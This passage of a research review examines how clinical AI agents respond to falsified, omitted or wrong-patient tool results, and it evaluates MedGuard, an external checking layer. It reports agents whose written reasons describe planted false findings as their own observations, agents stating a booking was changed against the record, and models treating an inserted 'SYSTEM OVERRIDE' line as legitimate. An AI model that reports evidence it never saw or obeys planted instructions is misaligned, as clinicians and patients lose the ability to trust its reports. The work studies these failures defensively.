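The agents' written reasons would not have helped a reviewer catch these errors. Roy and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 read the reasons and label whether they mentioned a disagreement with the false finding. In ten of the eleven combinations of model and condition with at least one commission error, no reason mentioned a disagreement. In the other, 2 of 13 did. The agents usually cited the image as the basis for the new, wrong answer.

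In one case, Opus 5 first wrote that the diaphragm had its normal curve and that "there is no flattening to suggest hyperinflation" (overfilled lungs). After the false statement from a radiologist, it described the same image as showing "hyperexpanded lungs with loss of the normal diaphragmatic dome contour". Anyone who read only the second explanation would think the agent had found the abnormality itself. A single model did all the labelling, with no human check, so the exact rates are uncertain, but labelling error is unlikely to explain this example.

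Telling the agent to verify automated findings against the image seemed to help (last column of the table), but none of the improvements is statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and the agent still never mentioned a conflict in its reasons. The researchers also tried two other wordings of the radiologist's attribution, and the commission-error rate stayed at 53.8% or higher for every model.

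All these percentages are rough. Roy and colleagues stopped at 20 of a planned 251 questions and put the uncertainty at about 20 points in either direction. The four models come from one company and ran with different reasoning settings. All the questions had yes-or-no answers, so the audit did not test whether an agent would accept a kidney mass on the wrong side or notice that a report had omitted the mass.

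A bigger problem with comparing the tool to the radiologist is that the two conditions differed in much more than the name of the source. Agents received the tool result as data, and only if they asked for it, whereas they always received the radiologist's statement, which was in prose. When an agent skipped the tool, the case still counted as resistance to the false finding. Excluding those cases nearly doubles the commission-error rate for Sonnet 5 but raises it by no more than five points for the other models. This narrows the gap between the tool and the radiologist but does not close it.

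This matters particularly for radiology reports, which a person writes but the agent receives through a tool. The audit did not test that combination, and Roy and colleagues list it as one of two conditions they would add next. Until someone tests it, there is no way to tell whether Opus 5 would treat a false CT report more like the tool result, which changed 1 of its 13 correct answers, or like the radiologist's statement, which changed 10.

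### False images, measurements and histories

Larger experiments also suggest that agents follow what they receive, though not all of these experiments show misplaced trust. *Meissa* (2026) presents a medical agent that works with images and text, and tests it with tools that return random images. On chest X-ray questions from the MIMIC records, the agent scored 72.0% normally, 60.1% with its tools switched off and 58.6% with random images. On pathology questions the scores were 75.2%, 72.1% and 56.6%. The agent did worse with random images than without tools on all four image benchmarks. If it had recognized the images as useless, it could have answered as it did without tools, so it was probably using at least some of them as evidence. Rewording the tools' output while keeping its meaning changed accuracy by less than four points on every benchmark.

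The drop was even larger in *DeepTumorVQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions about CT scans. With 10% noise in the tools' measurements, accuracy on measurement questions fell from 64.8% to 39.6%. Comparing the volumes of two kidneys was among the tasks most affected, because a small error can change which one appears larger. But the agent had only the measurements, not the image, so it could not detect the errors. The result shows how much the agent depended on its tools, and a careful human with the same numbers would have got many of the same answers wrong.

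*Med-Agentic* (2026) compares false and missing information more cleanly, though within a model's own reasoning. For 6,033 cases, the researchers edited one part of the reasoning the model had written about an image, then had the model produce only the final answer again, with the image still available.

Deleting an irrelevant part changed 4.6% of the answers, and deleting a relevant observation changed 13.4%. Replacing an observation with one that contradicted it changed 22.8%, and accuracy fell from 69.7% to 55.6%. Of the answers that changed after a replacement, 72.4% moved towards the planted alternative. If tool returns work the same way, a body-part swap should do more harm than a dropped finding. That is a big assumption, because a model may rely on a tool more or less than on its own earlier reasoning.

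*DynamicDx* (2026) gave models a video of a patient and reversed some of the answers in the patient's medical history, while the test results stayed correct. With 80% of the answers reversed, every model became less accurate. An agent can sometimes recover from false information by ordering more tests, but the models that did so here did not make up the loss. The test was severe, because the models could not ask further questions about the history and few doctors would do well with a patient who gave so many wrong answers.

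False information does not always mislead agents. In *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*, about a fifth of the episodes with a misleading document ended in a high-severity error.

### Records from the wrong patient

An accurate report can mislead an agent if it belongs to another patient. In *Clinical Agents Don't Care*, Klang and colleagues tested whether agents notice this kind of mismatch, using emergency department records from MIMIC-IV. The agent had to copy diagnosis codes from the header of each visit into the patient's record, with one tool to extract information and another to store it. It could enter "UNKNOWN" if it was unsure, or abstain.

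Each batch contained ten visits by the same patient. The researchers ran a clean version, then versions with one visit changed. They replaced the whole header with another patient's, changed one digit of the medical record number, or shifted the patient's age. Six models made 1.2 million tool calls in total.

The agents usually copied the code anyway. GPT-4.1 entered "UNKNOWN" in 17.4% of the runs with a swapped header, but never detected a changed digit or a shifted age. GPT-4.1-nano, a smaller model, detected 4.4% of the swapped headers and under 1% of the other changes. GPT-5-chat never identified a mismatch. It left out a response in 12.6% of cases, which might reflect doubt, but hospital staff would not be able to tell from a blank what was wrong. The other models rarely abstained.

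These failures are stronger evidence than the *DeepTumorVQA* result that agents trust returned findings too much, because the agent had the information it needed to find the error. Nine other visits in the batch showed the correct identity, and comparing them takes no medical knowledge. The changed age is a weaker test, because patients get older between visits and a small difference might be real.

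The main reason for caution is that the task was clerical, and an agent told to copy codes might leave identity checks to another part of the system. An agent making a diagnosis would have more reasons to be suspicious, such as a prostate scan report for a woman. The models named in *Clinical Agents Don't Care* are also from 2025, and newer ones may do better. Still, the possible harm is serious. *Large Language Models in Clinical Neurology*, a systematic review, warns that similar mix-ups could lead to a stroke protocol for the wrong patient.

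This experiment resembles only the most obvious body-part swap in the kidney example, where the agent orders an abdominal CT and gets a chest CT that may be another patient's. If agents miss a different name or record number at the top of a page, they seem unlikely to reliably notice a change from "right" to "left" further down, though nobody has tested that directly.

### Guidelines with the warnings removed

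The closest evidence on harmful omissions comes from a test using clinical guidelines. Omar, Gorenshtien and colleagues (2026), in *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools*, wrote 500 short emergency and inpatient cases and gave them to 21 models. Each case came with a clinical question and two guideline excerpts, one authentic and one identical except for a single alteration, and the model had to choose the more trustworthy excerpt. The models chose the altered version in 40.6% of 10,500 decisions, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

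The models did worst on the changes most likely to hurt a patient. They chose the altered version 61.7% of the time when it lacked a drug warning. The rate was 54.9% both for missing allergy information and for a missing contraindication (a reason not to give a drug), and 54.2% for a wrong dose. They chose a guideline labeled as outdated only 11.9% of the time. DeepSeek Reasoner had the best overall accuracy, at 78.2%, but even it chose the altered version more than half the time when a warning was missing or a dose was wrong.

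These breakdowns need some caution because the counts by type of alteration do not match the study's totals. The counts sum to 12,002 decisions with 5,616 errors, but the study reports 10,500 decisions with 4,266 errors. Some decisions may appear under more than one type. The broad pattern is probably real because the gap between missing warnings and outdated labels is so large, but small differences between types mean little.

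The order of the excerpts also had a large effect. The models chose the first one 72.7% of the time. They identified the authentic guideline in 82.3% of cases when it came first and in only 36.7% when it came second, a difference of about 46 points. Whether the excerpt was authentic had a smaller effect. The models chose the first excerpt 82.3% of the time when it was authentic and 63.3% when it was not, a difference of 19 points.

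Many of the errors seem to come from not reading closely enough rather than from a considered decision to trust the altered text. In 67.2% of the wrong choices, the model described the two guidelines as equivalent or not meaningfully different. In another 17.6%, it explicitly chose by position, for example because a tool had returned that excerpt first. In 6.7%, it treated the planted text as a strength. One alteration inserted the words "SYSTEM OVERRIDE" and an instruction to prefer that document, and some models described this as a "structured override procedure".

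The models answered in a single step without calling any tools, so they were not agents in the usual sense, despite the study's title. They also had to pick one of the two texts and could not reject both. These limits make the test harsher than clinical work in one respect, because an agent could normally ask for help or look for a third source.

The test was easier in another respect, because the model had the complete guideline beside the altered one and could find the missing warning by comparing them line by line. An agent that receives a CT report with a dropped finding has no complete version to compare it with. Poor performance on the easier task therefore suggests that agents may also miss silently deleted findings, although the test used general guidelines rather than findings about one patient.

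### Turning "possible" into "definite"

With hedged wording, trusting a finding too much means treating a tentative statement as a firm one. *Possible or Definite?* (Du, Lu and Qu, 2026) tested whether models preserve doubt when they rewrite clinical text. The researchers collected 1,200 documents, including radiology reports, and marked 9,184 statements with one of five levels of certainty, ranging from "certain absent" to a level for conditions the text mentions only as something to check. Three models then summarized each document for another clinician and rewrote it in plain language for patients.

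In most cases, the models dropped about half of the statements or more. Of those they retained, only 34% to 46% kept their original level of certainty, while 38% to 45% became definite and only 1% to 2% became more tentative. In its clinician summaries, for example, Gemini 2.5 Flash retained about 50 of every 100 statements, 23 with their original certainty and 19 as definite claims.

An explicit instruction to keep uncertain statements uncertain raised the share that kept their original certainty by 7 to 19 points, but the best result was still only 62.5%. When asked directly, Gemini chose the correct level of certainty 78.4% of the time, so the loss seems to happen mainly when the model shortens or simplifies the text.

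About 35% of the marked statements are firm denials such as "no evidence of pneumonia", so the results do not measure hedges alone. The software that extracted the statements also made mistakes; two reviewers with medical backgrounds judged 82% of a sample correct. All three models are fairly old or small by current standards.

People have trouble with hedges too. *Data-Efficient Language Model for Assessing Pulmonary Embolism Diagnostic Certainty From Radiology Reports* notes that doctors interpret them inconsistently, which can delay treatment or lead to unnecessary procedures. Part of the problem is that radiologists sometimes hedge to protect themselves. *The rules of actionable reporting* distinguishes a proper expression of uncertainty from hedging, which it defines as "an evasive statement to avoid the risk of commitment". Still, a radiologist who writes "possible pneumonia" is not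 stating that the patient has pneumonia.

Rewriting matters for agents because the software that runs them may summarize earlier tool results to save space. If that summary shortens "possible right kidney mass" to "right kidney mass", every later step starts from the firmer statement, and the agent may order surgery instead of another scan. Du and colleagues did not test this. Their models rewrote documents but made no diagnoses.

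No study appears to have made all three alterations to tool returns. In the nearest, *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization* (2026), Paschali, Aali and colleagues made all three to the impression sections of CT and MRI reports. They replaced terms, including anatomical terms, words for certainty and names of diseases, using a dictionary of 247 entries that a radiologist had checked. Separately, they removed whole points from the impression, or a sentence or keyword if there was only one point. Six models then summarized the original and altered versions of 300 reports for patients.

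The models received only one version at a time, so a good summary of an altered report had to include the altered information. In one example, the researchers changed "mild" thickening of the gallbladder wall to "severe", and "no evidence" of inflammation to "cannot exclude". The summary for the patient described the thickening as severe and included the statement that inflammation "cannot be ruled out". That was the right response in this test, but a diagnostic agent that did the same would have passed on two errors.

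GPT-5-mini, the most faithful of the six models, failed to reflect 23.7% of the changed anatomical terms and 22.3% of the changed certainty terms, but only 8.1% of the changed disease names. It missed "suspicious" in 24 of 46 cases. It had less trouble with removals, which its summaries fully reflected 87% to 90% of the time. This is unsurprising, because a model can reflect a removal just by summarizing what is left. The experiment did not test whether the model noticed that anything was missing. GPT-5 scored the summaries, and it agreed only moderately with two radiologists, though about as well as they agreed with each other.

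The difference between disease names and anatomical terms could matter a great deal in an agent. If the agent condenses a report in the same way before its next step, it will usually keep the diagnosis but lose the body part more often. In the kidney case, the summary might keep "renal cell carcinoma" and drop "left". The agent would then have no side to compare with the pain on the patient's right, so it could no longer detect the swap.

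## The case that a changed diagnosis does not prove a failure

A diagnostic agent is supposed to change its diagnosis when the evidence changes, yet tests with altered findings usually count a changed diagnosis against it. Suppose an altered CT report puts a mass in the left kidney, and nothing else the agent can see or obtain contradicts it. An agent that plans for a mass in the left kidney has reasoned correctly from a false report, as most doctors would. On this view, a changed diagnosis is the agent's fault only if the agent could have known that the finding was wrong.

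### When an agent should defer to its tool

Suppose an agent answers yes-or-no questions about scans and is right 75% of the time on its own, while its image-analysis tool is right 95% of the time. Assume that "yes" and "no" are equally likely beforehand and that the agent and the tool make their errors independently. In 800 questions, they will disagree on 220. The tool will be right in 190 of these (800 × 0.95 × 0.25) and the agent in 30 (800 × 0.05 × 0.75), so

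$$P(\text{tool right} \mid \text{disagreement}) = \frac{0.95 \times 0.25}{0.95 \times 0.25 + 0.05 \times 0.75} \approx 86\%.$$

An agent that always yields to the tool will get 760 questions right instead of 600. It gains 190 correct answers where it was wrong and the tool was right, and loses 30 where it was right and the tool was wrong. Because it gives up its correct answer in all 30 of those cases, its commission-error rate would be 100%, even though yielding is the best policy it has. A test made up entirely of false findings would count the 30 losses but none of the 190 gains.

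Even an agent that is right 90% of the time should defer to this tool, because the tool would be right in 68% of their disagreements. The case for deferring is stronger if the two tend to fail on the same difficult questions, because fewer of the tool's errors are then on questions the agent gets right.

The same arithmetic shows when yielding is a mistake. If the tool is right only 60% of the time, the 75% agent is right in two-thirds of their disagreements. The agent's 75% is also an average over easy and hard questions. When it has good reason to be 99% sure of an answer, it should keep that answer, because even the 95% tool would be right in only 16% of such disagreements. If an independent source that is right 90% of the time agrees with the 75% agent, the probability that the 95% tool is right falls from 86% to 41%. In the kidney case, that source could be an ultrasound showing the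 mass on the right.

In practice, an agent usually acts without information about how reliable its tool is. Wang and Vemuri (2026), in *When the Tool Decides*, gave small language models a tool that predicts a scientific paper's subject from a citation network. The final answer of the largest model, Qwen2.5-7B, matched the tool's 97.6% to 99.2% of the time. Following the tool was sensible on average, since for papers whose neighbours in the network mostly shared their subject, the tool was right 71% of the time and the model alone only 42%. But a version of the agent that looked up the neighbours' known subjects instead was right 81% of the time. The agent could also have requested a score that flags doubtful predictions, but in 83% of queries it made a single tool call without checking that score.

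Choosing the best method for each paper would have raised accuracy from 48% to 66%, but the best selection rules Wang and Vemuri could build from the usual signs of uncertainty recovered at most about a third of that gain. Much of the loss therefore came from errors the agent had no obvious way to predict. The model is small and its instructions encouraged it to consult tools, so a stronger agent might do better.

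### Whether the contradiction ever reached the agent

*SSCBench* offers a way to measure how far this objection applies. In its main example, an agent tries to change an airline booking and the tool reports success, but the tester has secretly blocked the change. In one run, the agent tells the customer that the flight has changed and only afterwards rereads the booking. In another, it first rereads the booking, which still shows the old flight, and then tells the customer that the flight has changed. The agent makes the same false statement in both runs, but in the second it ignores evidence it already had.

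The benchmark has 120 cases from simulated retail and airline customer service. Five models attempted them in 1,191 runs with faults. A case qualifies only if the researchers can show that an agent could use ordinary tool calls, without inside knowledge, to find contradicting evidence before using the false information. They then record whether and when that evidence appeared in each run.

In the main analysis of the blocked bookings, agents treated the false success message as fact in 101 of 141 runs (72%). The record contradicting the message appeared before they first used it in only 17 of those 101 runs. It appeared afterwards in 27 and never appeared in 57, so the 72% overstates how often agents ignored contradicting evidence.

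DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-Terra both adopted the false message in every run, but the contradicting record never reached DeepSeek-V4-Pro and usually reached GPT-5.6-Terra too late (20 of 25 runs). The record reached GPT-5.6-Luna in time in all 29 of its runs, and that model adopted the message only once. When the researchers removed an interface cue that led agents to reread the booking, the number of runs with timely evidence fell from 54 of 115 to none, and adoption rose from 76 runs to all 115.

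In the 57 runs where the evidence never appeared, the agent could have looked for it, so these results are not an excuse for those runs. Whether it should have looked depends on how burdensome the check is and what is at stake. Rereading a booking takes one tool call, while a second CT scan costs money and exposes the patient to more radiation. Before an operation to remove a kidney, though, almost any check that the side is correct is worth doing.

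When the booking record arrived late, agents stopped endorsing the false claim in 26 of 27 runs, but a surgical patient would gain little from a correction that came after the operation.

### When keeping the diagnosis is the mistake

When a finding changes because the patient's condition has changed, the agent's answer should change too. Turk (2026), in *Counterfactual Evaluation Reveals Hidden Capability Profiles in Clinical LLMs and Agents*, treats an unchanged answer as the error. The study uses 224 cases prepared for tumour boards, the meetings where cancer specialists agree on treatment. Turk edits one fact in the case file and specifies in advance how the recommendations should change. For example, if a breast cancer goes from HER2-positive to HER2-negative, drugs that target the HER2 protein should no longer be recommended. A judging model gives 1 point for the correct change, 0.5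 for a partial change or for acknowledging the new fact without acting on it, and 0 for no change. The average is the *causal sensitivity score*.

Six models had sensitivity scores between 0.309 (GPT-5.4) and 0.473 (Grok 4.20). A more conventional score, based on how well the recommendations match those of expert oncologists, gave a very different ranking. Grok 4.20 came last, and GPT-5, which was fourth for sensitivity, came first. With only six models, the difference could easily be chance.

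The models responded fairly well when Turk added a failed earlier treatment, with scores of 0.582 to 0.868. They did much worse when Turk added or removed a past operation, with a best score of 0.172. This weakness is serious because a plan for drug treatment after surgery makes no sense if the patient never had the surgery.

Turk then repeated 100 of the surgery edits with a tool that reads the chart one section at a time, so the model received the altered fact as tool output. Five of the six models improved, by 2.5 to 20.3 percentage points, but the best reached only 27.3%. GPT-5.4 stayed at 5%, even though it read much the same sections as the others. If a test counted every changed answer as a failure, GPT-5.4 would probably look the most robust of the six.

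Turk's scoring can also err in the opposite direction, by giving a careful response a low score. Three medical professionals reviewed 100 of the scored answers and judged 37 of the edited cases medically incoherent, including 29 of the 49 with surgery edits. One kind of edit added curative surgery to the chart of a patient whose cancer had already spread. Others changed a fact in one section of the chart but left the original implied elsewhere. A model that detected the conflict and kept its recommendation scored 0, although the same response would pass a test of false findings. Scores were also low on the coherent surgery cases, but the reviewers saw only 20 of those.

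A diagnosis can also stay the same because the agent never used the test result. Zhu, Li and Mao (2026) tested an agent running on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* They gave it a patient's sex and main complaint, let it order up to five laboratory panels, and asked it to choose among 50 diagnoses. It ordered about three panels per case. Across 721 cases from MIMIC-IV, it was right 20.7% of the time with the real results and 19.6% of the time with no results.

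A 32-billion-parameter version gained 1.9 points from the real results, and 4.0 points for eight kinds of condition that these panels usually identify, such as acute kidney failure. If a tester falsified the laboratory values, the smaller agent's diagnoses would hardly get worse, so it would seem to resist false findings. Zhu and colleagues therefore recommend checking that agents use the results before attributing score differences to where the results came from. Both models are old and small, and many of the 50 diagnoses depend on imaging, so current agents may rely on laboratory results much more.

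*Conviction Without Evidence* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models that interpret medical images. Whether a model stuck to its verdict did not depend on whether the verdict was based on the image.

### Omissions that leave nothing to notice

The objection is hardest to answer when a finding is deleted without any indication, because the report may look just like one for a patient who never had the abnormality.

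What an agent should infer from an omission depends on what radiologists normally write. Suppose the agent estimates a 30% probability of a kidney mass before the scan, and radiologists mention 95% of the masses present (both figures are illustrative). If they say nothing about the kidneys in 90% of patients without a mass, a report that omits the kidneys has a likelihood ratio of 0.05/0.90, and the probability of a mass falls to about 2%. An agent that then stops suspecting a mass has reasoned well, even if a tester deleted the mention of one from the report.

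The result is different where radiologists nearly always describe the kidneys. If they omit the kidneys in only 10% of patients without a mass, the likelihood ratio is 0.05/0.10 and the probability falls only to about 18%. The omission is also unusual, so the agent should ask about it. A report template with a line for every organ would therefore make a fairer test of dropped findings than free text.

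Even experts may struggle to say how an agent should respond to a missing result. When Turk deleted mentions of biomarkers from the case files, the models scored between 0.225 and 0.406. But on individual cases of this type, the judging model agreed with the majority of medical reviewers barely more often than chance.

A tester can mark the gap explicitly, but the marker may itself reveal information. In *ClinVerse*, accuracy on the broad category of disease was 39.17% when missing tests returned an explicit "null" and 35.58% when they returned predicted results. The researchers suggest that the gaps contain clues to the diagnosis. Hospital doctors order tests for the diseases they suspect, so a missing test hints at which diseases they did not suspect.

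The predicted values may also have misled the agent in some cases. Chance could also explain the result, since accuracy in related experiments varied by about two points between runs, and the two methods were almost equally accurate on narrower diagnoses (31.91% and 31.73%).

Zhu and colleagues found a similar leak when they hid the names of diseases in patient summaries. Replacing the names with a placeholder raised the accuracy of a simple text classifier from 49.1% to 52.5%, while deleting them raised it only to 49.5%. The number and position of the placeholders probably showed how often the summary had named the disease. Whether the names were replaced or deleted hardly affected the language models they tested.

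Liao, Deng and Ren (2026), in *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis*, compared deletion with neutral marking more directly. They split each case into facts, showed five small open models different combinations, and measured how each combination changed each model's preference among the possible diagnoses. They flagged effects that looked medically wrong, such as a symptom's absence making an unrelated disease seem more likely. Deleting "no chest pain" removes information about chest pain but does not imply that the patient has it, so a model that treats the deletion as evidence of chest pain has made a mistake.

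Across 200 cases, replacing the hidden facts with "not specified" produced fewer suspicious effects than deleting them, for all five models. The average number of suspicious effects per case fell from 1.38 to 0.15 for BioMistral, but only from 2.38 to 2.17 for Qwen2.5. Some of the apparent misuse of evidence therefore came from how the researchers removed it.

Most of the strong effects were also medically reasonable. Five medical reviewers examined 130 of them and, after settling their disagreements, judged 111 valid, 8 questionable and 11 invalid. All 11 invalid effects involved absent or negated findings. In one, "no recent travel" increased support for an asthma attack. Liao and colleagues deliberately included many suspicious effects in this sample, so the invalid share of all strong effects could be lower.

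### How much of the objection survives

Researchers who think agents rely too heavily on their tools can accept most of this argument and still point to avoidable errors. In a commission-error test, such as the one by Roy and colleagues, the agent's own correct answer from the image is evidence against the false finding. This only partly answers the objection, because the agent has no confirmation that its first answer was right. If it had good evidence that the tool was 95% reliable, it should still defer to the tool on most questions, but it should also lower its confidence and mention the disagreement.

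Deference also cannot justify changing the description of the evidence. In an example from *Conviction Without Evidence*, a model read an electrocardiogram correctly and diagnosed a heart attack in the front wall of the heart. It ruled out one in the back wall because the tracing lacked certain signs, including tall R waves. When challenged with an argument for the back wall, the model reported tall R waves in the same tracing, although nobody had given it a new measurement.

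The effect of telling agents to verify tool results is further evidence that some of these errors are avoidable. Yang and colleagues found that agents given such instructions adopted fewer false results from web searches, code execution and a second language model, and largely kept their accuracy when the tools were right. The instruction contains no evidence about the question, so an agent that it helps to reject a false result probably already had, or could have obtained, what it needed to do so.

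*SSCBench* also includes errors that agents could detect without further search. In one set of cases, the researchers moved the date of a return flight to before the outbound flight, and both dates appeared in the same tool output. Agents adopted the false date in all 149 runs. A comparable clinical report would describe a mass in the right kidney under "findings" and in the left kidney under "impression".

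The objection is therefore stronger for some altered findings than for others. It hardly excuses an agent that accepts a chest report after ordering an abdominal scan, or a record with another patient's name on it. It is much stronger when left and right are swapped in the only available scan of a patient with no pain on either side. It almost fully excuses an agent when a finding is silently deleted from a report that would not normally mention the organ.

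### What a fair test must include

A fair test must show that the agent could have caught the error. Before running any agent, the tester should work through the altered case with only the tools, permissions and number of turns the agent will have, and find a source that contradicts the false finding. The log should record when the agent received that source. The tester should then group the runs by whether the agent received the source before using the finding, received it afterwards, or never received it. For each group, the report should give the number of runs and how often the agent adopted the false finding.

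The test also needs a version in which changing the diagnosis is correct. In the kidney case, the tester would move the mass to the left side in the CT report and make the ultrasound, the pain and the clinical notes match. *SSCBench* made a similar comparison by editing the booking record to agree with the false success message. Agents adopted the message in 47 of 56 runs with the original record and in all 56 with the edited one, when they had no reason to doubt it.

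Finally, some runs should withhold the finding entirely to show whether the agent uses it at all. The table shows how three kinds of agent would behave.

| Condition | Careful agent | Agent that copies every finding | Agent that ignores findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| False finding, and other evidence contradicts it | Questions the finding or orders a check | Changes its diagnosis | Keeps its diagnosis |
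| Changed finding, and all other evidence agrees | Changes its diagnosis | Changes its diagnosis | Keeps its diagnosis |
| Correct finding, compared with no finding | Becomes more accurate | Becomes more accurate | Stays about the same |

With only the false finding in the test, the agent that ignores findings could look as safe as the careful one.

Most tool results in the test should be correct, because an agent cannot sensibly decide how far to trust a tool that is always wrong. The tester should also tell the agent how reliable the tool is, or let it find out from earlier cases. An agent that identifies a real contradiction should get credit even if it leaves the diagnosis unchanged.

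A test that marks omitted findings as "not reported" also needs a control that marks an irrelevant finding the same way. If the agent changes its diagnosis in the control, it is reacting to the marker rather than to the missing evidence.

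## The case for checking tool results outside the model

An agent that reasons correctly from a false report can still cause a patient to lose the wrong kidney. Some researchers therefore argue that separate software should check tool results before the model uses them, and check the model's entries before they reach the patient's record. They assume that tools will sometimes return wrong results and that language models will sometimes accept them.

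Both assumptions have some support. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) audits 15 tools from ToolUniverse, a collection of scientific tools for agents that includes clinical-trial registry searches. Most of the confirmed failures arose before the agent had interpreted anything, and the results were often incomplete. The audit gives examples of such failures but cannot show how common they are. On whether models accept wrong results, Kraishan found that agents treated a fault as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool reported an error, but in only 58.8% when it returned a wrong value in the normal format. A prompt asking for a check after each call did not eliminate this difference.

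### Six kinds of tool fault

Zhan and colleagues built a benchmark for this problem and a defence to go with it. The benchmark, MedToolFault, reuses tasks from *MedAgentBench*, such as finding a patient's latest magnesium level or ordering potassium. It has 45 tasks for development and 255 for testing, with no patient in both sets. Sixty of the test tasks require the agent to change the record. The table shows how it creates each of its six classes of fault:

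| Fault | What happens | Test cases |
|---|---|---|
| Changed interface | The server rejects a search term, although its public documentation lists one that works | 152 |
| Temporary outage | A request fails with a service error | 255 |
| Old result | The tool returns an outdated value | 71 |
| Wrong patient | The response contains another patient's results | 104 |
| Conflicting sources | A preliminary result contradicts the official record | 104 |
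| Unclear write | The server times out; in half the cases it has saved the new entry, in the other half it has not | 120 |

The three faults that produce misleading evidence (old results, wrong patients and conflicting sources) account for only 279 of the 806 test cases. The tasks contain no imaging reports, so the wrong-patient fault is the closest match to a body-part swap.

The main measure is safe success, which means the agent answers correctly, makes every required change to the record and makes no forbidden ones. Forbidden changes include writing to the wrong patient's record, creating duplicates and taking unnecessary actions. If the agent leaves out a required order, the run fails, but the record does not count as unsafe.

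Zhan and colleagues tested nine configurations of eight small open models, running one model both with and without step-by-step reasoning. Without protection, the configurations failed 32.2% to 67.8% of runs with faults, counting only tasks that the same configuration had solved without faults.

### How MedGuard checks a result

The defence, MedGuard, is a program that sits between the agent and its tools. Suppose the agent asks for a patient's magnesium results and the tool returns another patient's. MedGuard then works through these steps:

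1. It requests the results again from the official record. If the server rejects the search term, MedGuard looks up the right one in the documentation, and if the server is down, it retries a limited number of times.
2. If the results run over several pages, it fetches all of them.
3. It discards any result whose patient reference or test code does not match the request.
4. It keeps only results marked as final, amended or corrected, which removes preliminary values.
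5. It returns the remaining results in the order and number that the agent asked for.

If MedGuard cannot complete these checks, the agent receives a general message that verification failed. MedGuard has no access to the answer key and uses only tools available to the agent. It cannot add a condition that the agent left out, so an agent that needs a result from the last 24 hours must still ask for one.

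Before MedGuard creates an entry, it checks for equivalent ones, and it checks again if the server times out. If exactly one new entry has appeared, it treats the write as complete. If none has appeared, it retries once, and if several have, it leaves the write unresolved. This works only if nobody else is making the same entry and new entries become visible immediately.

### What MedGuard gained, and where it did harm

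The table gives the share of runs that ended in safe success. The last column covers only the tasks that each model solved without a fault. For each of these tasks, Zhan and colleagues calculated how much MedGuard raised the success rate across the task's faults, and then averaged over the tasks.

| Model | No fault | Fault | Fault, with MedGuard | Gain on tasks solved without faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
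| Qwen3-8B, with reasoning | 87.8% | 44.8% | 88.6% | 46.6 points |
| Qwen3-8B, without reasoning | 52.9% | 22.8% | 43.4% | 44.7 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.1% | 29.5% | 52.6% | 41.7 points |
| Phi-4-mini | 23.5% | 6.7% | 14.1% | 32.5 points |
| Ministral-3-8B | 70.2% | 47.5% | 75.6% | 21.9 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 73.3% | 51.2% | 75.9% | 20.4 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.3% | 7.6% | 13.5% | 20.2 points |
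| Gemma-3-12B | 59.2% | 37.5% | 46.0% | 15.8 points |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 40.0% | 25.3% | 32.6% | 13.7 points |

In follow-up tests with four models, Zhan and colleagues compared MedGuard with two simpler remedies. One gave the agent a checklist, and the other used software to fetch the verifying evidence but left the model to interpret it. GPT-OSS-20B succeeded in 70.0% of faulted runs without protection, 69.4% with the checklist, 71.0% with the fetched evidence and 92.2% with MedGuard. Ministral gained about 10 points from either simpler remedy and 30 from MedGuard. For Llama, MedGuard had no clear advantage over the checklist. These comparisons are the strongest evidence for making the decision outside the model, at least when the model is small.

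Removing MedGuard's checks on reads lowered success by 6.5 points for Qwen3.5, 15.6 for Ministral and 9.8 for GPT-OSS. Removing its checks on writes lowered success by 4.8, 6.2 and 7.4 points, respectively. Removing the general retries and interface repairs made no clear difference. So although most of the faults were technical, much of the benefit came from verifying evidence. MedGuard also kept most of its advantage with these three models when every configuration was limited to 12 tool calls, counting the calls MedGuard itself made.

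Some of MedGuard's main reported gain may come from the test's design. A temporary outage happened only once, and one of MedGuard's preparatory calls could hit it before the agent made its own request. When Zhan and colleagues applied the outage to the agent's request instead, GPT-OSS scored 2.8 points lower with MedGuard than without it.

A higher success rate did not always mean a safer record. Among 202 faulted runs that required a change, unsafe record states fell from 67 to 5 for Gemma and from 36 to 13 for Qwen3.5. But they rose from 125 to 174 for Llama and from 22 to 71 for Phi, and also rose for Qwen2.5-14B and for Qwen3-8B with reasoning. This may be because weak agents that used to stop at the fault now get far enough to make a bad entry. When the server had saved an entry but timed out, MedGuard created no duplicates with any model, whereas an ordinary retry created 51 in 60 runs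 with Qwen3-8B in reasoning mode.

The opposite problem appeared in an extra set of tasks, in which agents had to act on data from another source. With Qwen3.5, MedGuard reduced unsafe states from 12 in 435 runs to none, but successes fell from 481 to 297 of 732. Successes also fell from 125 to 69 of 138 when there was no fault. Judging by the logs, this was probably because MedGuard had replaced detailed error messages with its general one, so the agent kept sending the same invalid request and never made the required entry. GPT-OSS improved from 519 to 726 successes on the same tasks, with no unsafe states.

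MedGuard also failed when its assumptions did not hold. When a saved entry stayed hidden from the next search, all four models failed all 60 runs. When a second program was making the same entry, GPT-OSS failed half of its 120 runs with MedGuard and all but three without it. Several people and programs often write to the same hospital records, so this is a serious limitation.

The gains shrank on questions that other researchers had written about MIMIC-IV records. Out of 500 faulted attempts, Qwen3.5 answered 89 correctly without protection, 108 with a checklist and 130 with MedGuard. GPT-OSS answered 133, 175 and 187 correctly. The difference between the checklist and MedGuard was within statistical uncertainty for every model.

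MedGuard's overhead was modest. In the main follow-up test, it made more tool calls but reduced the text that the models read and wrote by 18% to 37%, probably because the models spent fewer steps recovering from faults. On the MIMIC-IV questions, it increased the text by up to 8% for three of the four models. Zhan and colleagues did not compare waiting times or prices.

### Misleading documents in radiology records

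MedGuard can resolve a conflict because the benchmark designates one source as authoritative. Hospital records also contain letters and outside reports that are genuine but wrong, and no simple rule identifies them. *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*, by researchers at the Charité hospital in Berlin, evaluates checks on what agents write after reading such documents.

The agents had three kinds of task: recording whether anyone had communicated a finding, preparing the radiology part of a tumour board draft, and updating the status of a recommended follow-up. Three radiologists revised 48 invented scenarios until they agreed on the correct handling. In 43 of them, a second version contained a misleading statement of one of seven kinds:

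- an older finding that could pass for a current one (4 scenarios)
- background that suggests when a problem began but does not establish it (4)
- an outside description that contradicts the department's own report (7)
- a claim by a patient, practice or ward without evidence (9)
- a mention of earlier findings or examinations that nobody can produce (7)
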